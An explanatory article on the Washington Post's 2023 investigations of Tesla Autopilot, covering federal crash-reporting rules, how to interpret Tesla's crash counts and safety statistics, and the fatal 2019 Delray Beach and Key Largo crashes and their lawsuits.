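# The Washington Post's 2023 investigations of Tesla Autopilot crashes and of the roads where Autopilot could be used

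## What Autopilot is, who regulates it and what the Post published

Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that the electric-car maker Tesla offered in its American cars from 2014 until January 2026. It kept the car in its lane and maintained its speed and its distance from the car ahead, while the driver remained responsible for everything the car did. In 2023 The Washington Post published three investigations of the system. In June it counted Autopilot crashes in federal data, in October it reconstructed a fatal crash in Florida, and in December it reported that drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. The articles added to a long dispute over how to divide the blame for Autopilot crashes among inattentive drivers, Tesla and the regulators who allowed the system to stay on the road.

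### Autopilot's parts and the driver's duties

Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control controlled the accelerator and brakes to hold the driver's chosen speed and slow for traffic ahead. Autosteer turned the wheel to keep the car between the lane markings. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed for a December 2023 recall of about two million cars, calls the package "Basic Autopilot" and classifies it as Level 2.

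SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 1 system can steer or control speed, but not both, so cruise control alone belongs there. A Level 2 system does both together, but the driver's duties do not shrink, even though the car can seem much like a self-driving one from the driver's seat. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), from the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, requires the driver to stay "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task in some circumstances, and the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 2 the driver cannot wait for a prompt. If the car fails to detect a truck across the road, the driver has to notice both the truck and the car's failure to slow down.

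In the recall report, Tesla describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, who must keep both hands on the wheel, watch the road, and steer or brake whenever necessary for safety. The cars checked this with driver monitoring. Sensors measured the small turning force, or torque, from the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and Tesla also used a camera to watch the driver.

Full Self-Driving was a separate product, sold at extra cost. It followed a route through city streets as well as highways, stopping for traffic lights and making turns. Tesla's 2023 recall letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, describes the test version as a Level 2 feature, like Autopilot, although the name suggests more automation. Drivers therefore had the same legal duties with either product, though city streets were harder to drive on. Tesla has since dropped Autopilot in the United States. According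 to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*, new cars there come with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control only, and buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving.

### The roads Tesla had in mind

Every driving system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include weather, time of day, geography, traffic and the type of road. Tesla said Autosteer is "intended for use on controlled-access highways" with "a center divider, clear lane ...". The December article in The Washington Post collected these statements from user manuals, legal documents and the company's letters to regulators.

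A controlled-access highway, such as an interstate, is one that cars enter and leave by ramps. A rural road with stop signs does not qualify, nor does a divided highway that trucks can cross from a farm driveway. Tesla also told drivers in the Model X manual not to use Autosteer in construction zones or around cyclists and pedestrians.

A carmaker can state such limits in the manual or have the car enforce them. Ford and General Motors chose enforcement. Their hands-free systems switch on only along highways that the companies have mapped beforehand, as Kelley Blue Book's *Washington Post Challenges Tesla on Autopilot* explains. This is geofencing, the use of the car's position and a map to allow a feature only in certain places. Tesla mostly relied on the manual. Autosteer would still steer the car on a residential road or one without a center divider, though Tesla's instructions for the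 Model S said the system might cap the car's speed there and display a message.

"Intended for use" is softer language than "operational design domain", and the difference matters in the later arguments, but federal crash investigators have treated the two as equivalent. In a 2020 report on a fatal Florida crash, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), they wrote that the road was outside Autopilot's design domain and that Tesla did not limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.

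### Two federal agencies with unequal powers

Those investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent body that studies crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets vehicle safety standards and investigates defects. NHTSA can demand a recall if it believes a defect poses an unreasonable risk, while the NTSB can only make recommendations (Claims Journal, 2019).

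Both agencies may look at the same crash. In June 2016 NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Autopilot and automatic emergency braking on Tesla's Model S and Model X. Through that investigation, the NTSB learned of a fatal crash the month before in Williston, Florida, and began its own inquiry. In such cases NHTSA examines whether a whole line of vehicles has a safety defect, while the NTSB examines why one crash happened, which can include the conduct of other agencies. The NTSB investigated the 2019 crash that the Post later reconstructed and found that one contributing factor was NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers had built adequate safeguards into Level 2 systems.

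A NHTSA defect investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. If the agency remains concerned, it moves to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either seeks a recall or closes the case. Driver error does not automatically end an investigation. In its 2023 order, NHTSA wrote that misuse of a driver-assistance system, including overreliance on it, may create a foreseeable risk and a potential safety defect. It cited a 1975 appeals-court decision about the foreseeable misuse of pickup trucks. So a driver can be legally responsible for a crash while the car also has a defect that the maker must fix, though much of the public argument about Autopilot assumes that only one of these can be true.

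### What companies had to report

Before 2021, NHTSA learned of crashes involving driver assistance haphazardly, through news stories, complaints and information from manufacturers. In June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which required more than 100 companies to report certain crashes. It has amended the order several times. The version in force when the first Post article appeared took effect on May 15, 2023, so most of the crashes the Post counted were reported under earlier versions.

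A crash on a public road involving a Level 2 system had to be reported only if the system was in use at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began to the end of the crash, and the crash involved a death, a person taken to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, a vehicle that needed towing, or a "vulnerable road user", a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For example, Tesla did not have to report a crash in which a car on Autopilot dented a parked car and drove away.

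According to The Washington Post's *Teslas running Autopilot involved in 273 crashes reported since last year* (2022), NHTSA chose the 30-second window partly out of concern that manufacturers could otherwise leave out crashes in which the software shut off just before impact. The agency was investigating 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and in those crashes Autopilot had shut off, on average, less than one second before impact. The May 2023 amendment widened the definition of "engaged" further, to cover a driver's attempt to switch the system on even if the car rejected it.

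The reporting deadline ran from when a company received notice of a crash. NHTSA defined notice broadly to include a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a press report, whether or not the company had verified it. Companies had to report crashes involving a death, a hospital trip or a vulnerable road user within one day and update the report on the tenth day. They had five days to report crashes involving only a tow-away or an airbag deployment. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists the five-day deadline among the main changes of that spring. A company that failed to report risked penalties of up to $26,315 per violation per day, up to a total of about $131.6 million for a related series of violations.

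NHTSA published most of what it received, but a company could ask it to treat three items as confidential business information: the version of the system's hardware and software, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) shows that the earlier version of the order had the same three exceptions, with slightly different wording for the first. A reader of the public files needs the software version to tell Autopilot from Full Self-Driving, and the operational design domain entry to tell whether the manufacturer considered the road suitable. Tesla asked for confidentiality, and its entries in the software field read "redacted, may contain confidential business information".

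The reporting rules have since changed again. NHTSA's current page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, no longer lists a tow-away among the events that make a Level 2 crash reportable, so counts from mid-2025 onward are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

### What the public knew before June 2023

NHTSA released the first data from the order on June 15, 2022. Companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with Level 2 systems since the previous July, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Honda came next with 90. Until then, the agency had publicly discussed only 42 crashes that it had looked into since 2016, 35 of them involving Teslas.

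They were also incomplete. NHTSA had information on injuries for only 98 of the 392 crashes. It warned against ranking manufacturers by the totals because it did not know how many cars each had on the road with these systems or how far they had driven. Michigan Public's *Nearly 400 car crashes in 11 months involved automated tech* (2022) also cautioned that Tesla's cars send crash data to the company over the air, so Tesla learns of crashes that other makers may never hear about.

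Sources differ on the number of deaths in that release. The Post's reporters wrote in June 2023 that authorities had at first counted "only three deaths definitively linked to the technology", and Newser's *Tesla Autopilot Crashes Way More Common Than Thought* repeated that figure. But on the day of the release, The Washington Post had tied five of the six deaths in the data to Teslas. Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022) gives the same split, with five in Teslas and one in a Ford. The reporters may have applied a stricter test in 2023, but they did not explain one, and five seems the safer number. The Fortune story also covered NHTSA's next batch of data, which added ten deaths in Tesla crashes. This brought the public total to 15 by October 2022, well above the three that the Post took as its starting point.

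A week before the data release, NHTSA had raised its investigation of the emergency-vehicle crashes to an engineering analysis covering some 830,000 Teslas. Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*, reported from the agency's documents that it had examined 191 crashes and set aside 85 because other drivers had played a part or because it knew too little about them. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main cause appeared to be the use of Autopilot where it had limitations, for example off limited-access highways or in rain, snow or ice. NHTSA also found that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash.

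### The three articles

On June 10, 2023, The Washington Post published *17 fatalities, 736 crashes* by Faiz Siddiqui and Jeremy B. Merrill. The article used Standing General Order data, police accounts and interviews to examine how many crashes had involved Autopilot and whether the number was rising.

On October 6, Trisha Thadani, Rachel Lerman, Imogen Piper, Siddiqui and Irfan Uraizee published *The Final 11 Seconds of a Fatal Tesla Autopilot Crash*, about a single crash that killed Jeremy Banner in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. They asked what the car and its driver did just before the crash, and whether Tesla was partly responsible. *Elon Musk* (2023), a post on DSHR's Blog, reproduced the team's list of evidence: hundreds of court documents, dash-cam photos, a video from a nearby farm, satellite imagery, the NTSB's files and Tesla's own data log from the car.

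Thadani, Siddiqui, Lerman and colleagues followed on December 10 with The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers run Autopilot where it's not intended* (2023). They examined why drivers could use Autopilot on roads outside its intended domain and what had happened when they did. Their sources were manuals, court records, correspondence with regulators, and video from a Tesla and from police body cameras. Tesla had not responded to the Post's questions for the June article, but this time it answered at length on X, the social network owned by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. In *Tesla Issues Response Defending Autopilot*, Hope (2023) called this uncharacteristic for a company that had disbanded its public relations department.

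## How the Post counted crashes and what the count can show

Siddiqui and Merrill used the crash files that NHTSA publishes under the Standing General Order. The Washington Post found 807 crashes in them involving driver assistance, some as early as 2019. Teslas accounted for 736, and Subaru came second with 23. Seventeen of the Tesla crashes were fatal, 11 of them since May 2022, and the files also listed five serious injuries. Four of the fatal crashes involved a motorcycle and one involved an emergency vehicle.

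Nearly two-thirds of Tesla's reported crashes had happened in the previous year, while Full Self-Driving was growing from about 12,000 users to nearly 400,000. Experts told the reporters that this expansion and Tesla's removal of radar sensors from its cars had probably contributed to the rise in crashes. The public files could not be used to check this, because Tesla had redacted the software version. For the same reason, the "736 Autopilot crashes" in the headlines were crashes with either Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. In some entries, including ones covering three deaths, it was "unknown" whether either system was on. The reporters did not make clear whether their count of 17 fatal crashes included those deaths.

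### The school-bus crash

One of the 736 crashes happened in Halifax County, North Carolina, in March 2023. Tillman Mitchell, 17, stepped off a school bus that had its stop sign out and its red lights flashing, according to a police report. A Tesla Model Y on Highway 561, allegedly on Autopilot, hit him at 45 mph without slowing. The impact threw him into the windshield and then onto the road. He survived with a fractured neck and a broken leg, needed a ventilator, and still had trouble with walking and memory when the article appeared.

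The authorities said the driver had fixed weights to the steering wheel so that the car would detect hands. They charged the driver with reckless driving, passing a stopped school bus and striking a person, the last a felony. Mitchell's great-aunt, Dorothy Lynch, thought the driver had made the mistake of trusting the technology too much, and she said automated driving should be banned.

If the police account is right, the driver deliberately defeated a safeguard, and the car also failed to slow for a person in its path. The federal files show little of this because Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its summary of the crash. The agency later described a March 2023 crash in North Carolina that matches this one. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA investigators concluded from public information that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the pedestrian, and could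 have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The Post kept updating its count, which reached 19 fatal crashes by October 2023. In February 2024, in a passage quoted by the blogger Bernie Goldbach, it reported more than 900 Tesla crashes since 2021, at least 40 of which had caused "serious or fatal injuries". The 40 covers serious injuries as well as deaths, so its nearest equivalent from June 2023 is about 22, the sum of the 17 fatal crashes and the five serious injuries.

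### Why 91% of reports is not a crash rate

Teslas made up 736/807, or 91%, of the crashes in the Post's count. That does not tell us how Tesla's systems compared with other companies' for safety. The number of reports that a company files depends on three quantities:

reports = miles driven with the system × crashes per mile × share of those crashes that the company learns about

Only the number of reports is public. Tesla had 736 and all the other companies together had 71, a ratio of about 10.4 to 1. Suppose every company learned of the same share of its crashes. Tesla's crash rate would then be about 10.4 times the other companies' combined rate if its drivers covered as many assisted miles as all the others together, equal to it if they covered 10.4 times as many, and about half of it if they covered 20 times as many.

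NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage or how many cars they have made. Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that Tesla's numbers were a cause for concern. But he wanted to know whether the crashes were worse or whether Tesla drivers covered far more miles with Autopilot on. The Post wrote that wider use of Tesla's systems, in a broader range of conditions, probably explained the gap between Tesla and Subaru.

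Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. Tesla receives crash data automatically, which raises its share of the reports compared with makers that rely on customers' accounts. But after questioning other makers of Level 2 systems, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's automatic reporting did not fully explain the difference.

Even Tesla's 91% share of the crashes depends on how one cleans the files. CarAdvice's *Tesla's semi-autonomous driving tech killed 11 people in the US*, an Australian article from the same week, gave 754 Teslas out of 916 crashes in the NHTSA data, or 82%. CarAdvice counted only from July 2021, yet its total was higher than the Post's, which covered a longer period. Most of the difference comes from Honda. CarAdvice listed 108 Honda crashes, but the Post can have counted at most 23, because Subaru ranked second in its count with 23.

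Neither outlet explained its filtering. One plausible explanation is that the Post left out reports in which nobody had confirmed that the system was on. That rule would remove few Tesla crashes, because Tesla's data logs usually show whether the system was on, but many crashes involving cars from makers that rely on customers' accounts. Duplicates may also have contributed, since companies file updated versions of the same report. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) kept only the latest version of each report in a later count. The two Tesla totals differ by just 18, so the number of Tesla crashes is much more reliable than Tesla's share.

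Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, took a harsher view than Koopman. She told the Post that Tesla was having "more severe — and fatal — crashes than people in a normal data set". About 2.3% of the 736 crashes were fatal. But the reporting order covered only the more serious Level 2 crashes, whereas ordinary crash records include many minor collisions. One would therefore expect a higher proportion of deaths among the reported crashes for any make of car.

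Some coverage treated every report as a crash that Autopilot had caused. FOX6 wrote in *Tesla 'Autopilot' crashes and fatalities surge, despite Musk's claims* that Autopilot "has led to 736 crashes and 17 deaths". NHTSA had warned the Post against that inference, since the files can include crashes that driver assistance did not cause. Tesla had to report a crash even if another driver hit one of its cars.

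### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla knows how far its customers drive. *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), Tesla's reply to the Post's December article, reports one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, and one per 1.40 million miles for Tesla drivers not using it. It gives a United States average of one crash per 652,000 miles in 2021. By these figures, Autopilot users drove 3.5 times as far between crashes as other Tesla drivers, and 7.4 times as far as the national average. Tesla called its data "incontrovertible".

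The national comparison mixes different kinds of crash. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the hood's pedestrian protection deploys, and that Tesla's published rates typically count only those. Airbags deployed in 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. If the 652,000-mile figure covers all police-reported crashes, the equivalent for airbag crashes is 652,000/0.18, or about 3.6 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage falls from 7.4 times to 1.3. This correction is rough and may be too harsh on Tesla, because Tesla also counts some crashes in which no airbag deploys, and many crashes in the national figure involve more than one car.

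Tesla misses some severe crashes too, because a car cannot send data if it has no cellular connection or its antenna is broken. NHTSA's investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about from the cars' data. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office raised the same problem with Tesla's safety figures for Full Self-Driving.

Comparing Autopilot with other driving in Teslas avoids some of these difficulties, but drivers use Autopilot mainly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023), a peer-reviewed study, tried to correct for this difference in roads. It used Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021 to compare Autopilot with manual driving in which safety features such as automatic emergency braking were on.

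The mix of road types came from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In a separate national study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars, the crash rate per mile was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways.

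The first quarter of 2021 shows how the correction works. Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without. If *f* is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, then:

0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9

This gives about 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. Drivers in the national study did 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's overall rate would be:

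0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 ≈ 38.6

The same steps raise the manual rate only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%. Across all 11 quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot does worse than manual driving.

Goodall also adjusted for age, since Tesla owners are concentrated between 50 and 70 and include few of the youngest drivers, who crash most. The adjustment raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. It matters mainly for comparisons with the national average, because the same owners drive with Autopilot on and off.

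The 10% figure is uncertain because the MIT data came largely from the Boston area and some roads with 55 mph limits are not freeways. The result depends even more on which crashes are counted. Goodall used all crashes serious enough to report to police, judging these closest to Tesla's definition. For airbag crashes alone, the national study had 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 on other roads. Using those rates would barely reduce Autopilot's advantage, but they are based on only about nine crashes. Goodall's study also could not correct for drivers who switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when the risk of a crash is higher.

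Tesla's crash rate for driving without Autopilot is also questionable. Until early 2021, the company reported this driving in two groups, which averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features on and 69.7 without them. In January 2023 it revised its past reports and merged the groups. Automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive, so one would expect the merged rate to be close to 48.7. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that it averaged 71.3. Goodall could not establish why, but considered an unusual definition of "active safety features" and missing data as possible explanations. With 48.7 as the baseline, Autopilot's 3.5-fold advantage would drop to about 2.4-fold, before any correction for road type.

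These corrections show that Tesla's published numbers cannot support a claim that Autopilot makes driving several times safer. They do not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous, and it still comes out slightly ahead in Goodall's adjusted figures.

### What NHTSA found behind the reports

NHTSA's investigators could read the accounts that Tesla had withheld from the public. They reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, they relied on in-depth assessments of the cars' video, event data recorders and logs. For the other 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives, with video and logs for some. The table gives NHTSA's results.

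| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally turned off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
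| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), treats the top three groups, 467 crashes in all, as relevant to its investigation. The other 489 cannot all be counted as false alarms, because NHTSA could not tell what had happened in 131 of them and 75 involved Full Self-Driving, a different Tesla product. In another 246, NHTSA blamed another vehicle or found no relevant link to Autopilot.

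The expansion of Full Self-Driving probably contributed to the surge in reports. In the review, the system accounted for 15 of the 446 earlier crashes (3%) and 60 of the 510 later ones (12%). But most of the later crashes that NHTSA could classify were not in the Full Self-Driving group.

All 13 fatal crashes in the relevant groups were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people. Another 16 fatal crashes fell outside those groups. The review and the Post's count cover different periods, so readers cannot subtract crashes from the Post's 17. But a raw count of fatal reports includes some crashes in which Autopilot played no part.

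NHTSA then examined whether drivers could have avoided the frontal collisions. For 109 of the 143 from the earlier period, it had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. A car at 65 mph travels about 475 feet in five seconds. In only eight crashes would the hazard have been visible for less than two seconds.

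The investigators also had data on the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver did not brake, or braked less than one second before impact, in 82% of them, and did not steer, or steered less than one second before impact, in 78%. Yet these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not adequately kept drivers watching the road.

This is stronger evidence of a safety problem than the Post's totals, because it identifies a way in which the driver and the car repeatedly failed together. It still cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, because the investigators studied only crashes and not the far more numerous trips on which a driver noticed a hazard and braked. NHTSA wrote that it had not relied on a simple comparison of report counts to find a defect.

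### Crash reporting since 2023

The latest amendment to the reporting order took effect on June 16, 2025. It removed the one-day deadline and gave companies five days to report the most severe crashes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies include less severe crashes in monthly reports. NHTSA also stopped requiring updates when a company has nothing new to report, and it generally asks for only one company's report on each crash.

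NHTSA's crash-reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and the agency planned a rule to make it permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* to collect the reports for another three years.

Tesla's total has grown to nearly 4,000 crashes, about 85% of all Level 2 reports, according to the October 2026 update of Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the monthly count rose from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July. Four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. The order no longer covers crashes that involve only a tow-away, but that change should have reduced the count, so it cannot explain the increase.

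More recently, Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, 414 of them away from highways (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). These totals are a poor guide to the system that the Post investigated, because Full Self-Driving has spread since 2023 and new American Teslas no longer come with Autopilot. Electrek believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's, which could explain many of the crashes. Tesla still redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. NHTSA is investigating why Tesla apparently filed some reports late, according to the Associated Press's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

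## Two fatal Florida crashes and what the evidence showed

The Post examined the seconds before two Florida crashes that happened eight weeks apart in 2019. In each, a driver using Autopilot failed to react to a hazard ahead, on a road that did not fit Tesla's description of where Autosteer was meant to be used. Tesla settled the first family's lawsuit before trial. The second case went to trial, and a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

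### The last seconds at Delray Beach

Before sunrise on March 1, 2019, Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving his Model 3 to work on US 441. The highway has a median, but vehicles can cross it from side roads and driveways. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign, rolled past it and began to cross Banner's lanes at about 11 mph. His car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him.

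Thadani and colleagues turned the evidence into a timed 3D animation. They built the highway from satellite imagery and OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and moved the car along it at the speeds in Tesla's data log, which also recorded when Autopilot's features switched on and off. They used diagrams, dash-cam stills and a farm surveillance video that only the Post had obtained to refine the car's position and plot the truck's. The Post's *Inside the final seconds of a deadly Tesla Autopilot crash*, the same article under another headline, explains that the team left Banner out of the animation because his movements were uncertain.

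The Post's captions, which DSHR's Blog quotes, give the intervals between the first events. A 2025 appeals-court opinion in the family's lawsuit, by Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, puts the start of Autopilot about ten seconds before the collision. Together they give this approximate sequence:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| −12 | Banner sets cruise control to 69 mph, where the limit is 55 |
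| −10 | He switches on Autosteer |
| −8 | The car stops detecting his hands on the wheel |
| −1.6 | Braking from here could still avoid the crash, by the Post's calculation |
| 0 | The car hits the trailer at about 69 mph |
| +17 | Autopilot's first warning about his hands would have come |
| +40 | The car coasts to a stop, 1,680 feet down the road |

The warning comes so late because, at Banner's speed, Autopilot allowed about 25 seconds without detectable hands on the wheel, enough time for the car to cover nearly half a mile. The driver monitoring could therefore have worked as Tesla designed it and still have given Banner no warning before he died.

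Levin (2019) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that Banner's hands were not on the wheel. The log shows only that the torque sensor did not detect them, and the sensor can miss a light grip. Either way, Banner did not steer or brake in the last eight seconds before the crash.

The car did not either, and Tesla told the NTSB that Autopilot's vision system had not consistently tracked the truck as an object or threat. A former Autopilot employee told the Post that engineers were still working on this problem in 2021, when Tesla had staff label many images of trucks side-on to the car. Because of the cameras' angle, a trailer could appear to float 20 feet above the road, like an overpass, or to sit 25 feet below it.

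### Could braking have saved him?

The Post's main addition to the NTSB's findings was that braking even 1.6 seconds before impact could have avoided the collision. At 69 mph a car travels 101.2 feet per second, so the distance available was:

101.2 × 1.6 ≈ 162 feet

The distance is 160 feet at 68 mph and 164 feet at 70 mph. The Post compared this distance with *Car and Driver*'s braking test of a 2019 Model 3 with all-wheel drive and Michelin Pilot Sport 4 summer tires.

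The choice of tires matters. *Car and Driver* also tested a 2019 long-range Model 3 on all-season tires, in an article reposted as Symmetrical Data Security's *Our Tesla Model 3 Hasn't Delivered Big Savings in Maintenance Costs* (2021). That car needed 172 feet to stop from 70 mph. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so from 69 mph it would need:

172 × (69/70)² ≈ 167 feet

That is five feet more than the car had, so it would have reached the truck's path at about 12 mph. But braking would have delayed its arrival by about 1.1 seconds, during which the truck would have moved another 18 feet. With good tires, the car would have stopped in time, and with ordinary ones it would either have missed the trailer or hit it at a speed that Banner would very probably have survived.

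The 1.6 seconds start when the brakes are applied hard, but a driver first has to see the truck and move a foot to the pedal. If that takes 1.5 seconds, Banner had to notice the truck about three seconds before impact, from a little over 300 feet away. Tesla argued in court that it was "undisputed" he could have avoided the crash by paying attention. The Post's calculation makes that plausible, but it also means that a car able to recognize the truck could have prevented the death without the driver's help.

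### Who was to blame for Banner's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Banner's inattention "due to overreliance on automation". It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving. It also faulted Tesla for allowing the system on roads like this stretch of US 441, which it called "clearly outside" Autopilot's intended environment.

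The truck driver told investigators that the approaching cars had looked farther away in the dark, and that he should have been more careful at the stop sign. Prosecutors did not charge him. Banner's family sued him and settled.

Overreliance is harder to establish than inattention, since Autopilot had been on for only ten seconds and nobody knows what Banner was thinking. The family pointed to Tesla's marketing. Banner had researched Teslas for years, and around the time he bought his, the company's website showed a video with the words "The car is driving itself." The video was about Full Self-Driving, and a Tesla engineer later testified that a team had mapped the route beforehand. The family's lawyers argued that Tesla's marketing did not always distinguish Autopilot from Full Self-Driving. Tesla answered that Banner was a software engineer who had bought an enhanced version of Autopilot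 and turned down the Full Self-Driving option.

Tesla also said that nothing in the record "went awry" with the car, and that any car could hit a vehicle that suddenly crossed its path. Before using Autosteer for the first time, Banner had to accept a message that it was for highways with "no cross-traffic". The warning supports Tesla's defense, but it also shows that Tesla knew of the danger, and Tesla still let him turn on Autosteer on a road with cross-traffic. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher, told the Post that drivers are responsible for understanding the technology's limits, but that some will assume a system that turns on must be meant for the road they are on.

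In 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, allowed the family to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The Day's *Lawsuits test Tesla claim that drivers are solely responsible for crashes* (2024), a reprinted Post article, quotes Scott's finding of a "genuine" dispute over whether Tesla had created a foreseeable danger to others. The evidence included Tesla engineers' testimony that the company had not changed Autopilot to address the limitations behind a similar death in 2016, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Faces Engineer Claims In Autopilot Fatal Crash Case*.

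A Florida appeals court reversed Scott's decision in February 2025. Under Florida law, Kuntz wrote, punitive damages for negligence require conduct as bad as criminal manslaughter. The court found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", that it met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The court did not decide whether the car was defective, a claim that has to meet a much lower standard. No jury decided that either, because Tesla settled with the family on confidential terms. Claims Journal (2025) reported that a court filing disclosed the settlement on July 7, 2025, just before the Key Largo case went to trial.

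### The end of the road in Key Largo

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S on a rural road in Key Largo that ended at a T-intersection. Dash-cam footage in the Post's December 2023 article shows the car passing five yellow signs marking the turn, then a blinking light and a stop sign. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car ran straight through the intersection and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side.

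Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped there to look at the stars and were standing beside the Tahoe. The collision threw Benavides 75 feet into the woods and killed her. Angulo survived with broken bones and a traumatic brain injury. The Post also obtained police body-camera footage in which McGee, visibly shaken, said he had been "driving on cruise" and had looked away to find the phone.

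The speed limit was 45 mph, and accounts of the car's speed differ. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Autopilot system is coming under fire again for its safety record* repeats the Post's figure of about 70 mph, while Tesla said McGee had been driving at a steady 60. At the trial, the victims' lawyer put the speed at 62 mph. The lawyer had no reason to understate it, so 62 is the best figure, and the Post's was probably somewhat high.

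### Tesla's reply, tested against the trial

On December 11, 2023, the day after the Post's article appeared, Tesla published a rebuttal that dealt mostly with this crash. It accused the Post of misreporting the lawsuit and omitting facts that suggested the driver was at fault.

Tesla first argued that McGee had accepted responsibility. He had told police, "I expect to be the driver and be responsible for this," and he later testified that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. The victims' side had sued him first and settled with him. These points were accurate, and the jury later assigned him most of the fault. But Tesla also said that his testimony refuted the idea that he had been misled, over-reliant or complacent, although a driver can know that he is legally responsible and still count on the car to catch his mistakes. At the trial, McGee said, "I trusted the technology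 too much." Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) reports that he had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something in front of it.

Tesla had a better argument about the accelerator. Tesla said Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on this road, but McGee was pressing the pedal to go faster, and the display showed the warning "Cruise control will not brake." This matters in judging the crash because McGee had overridden the part of Autopilot that could have slowed the car. Business groups supporting Tesla on appeal made the same fact their central argument.

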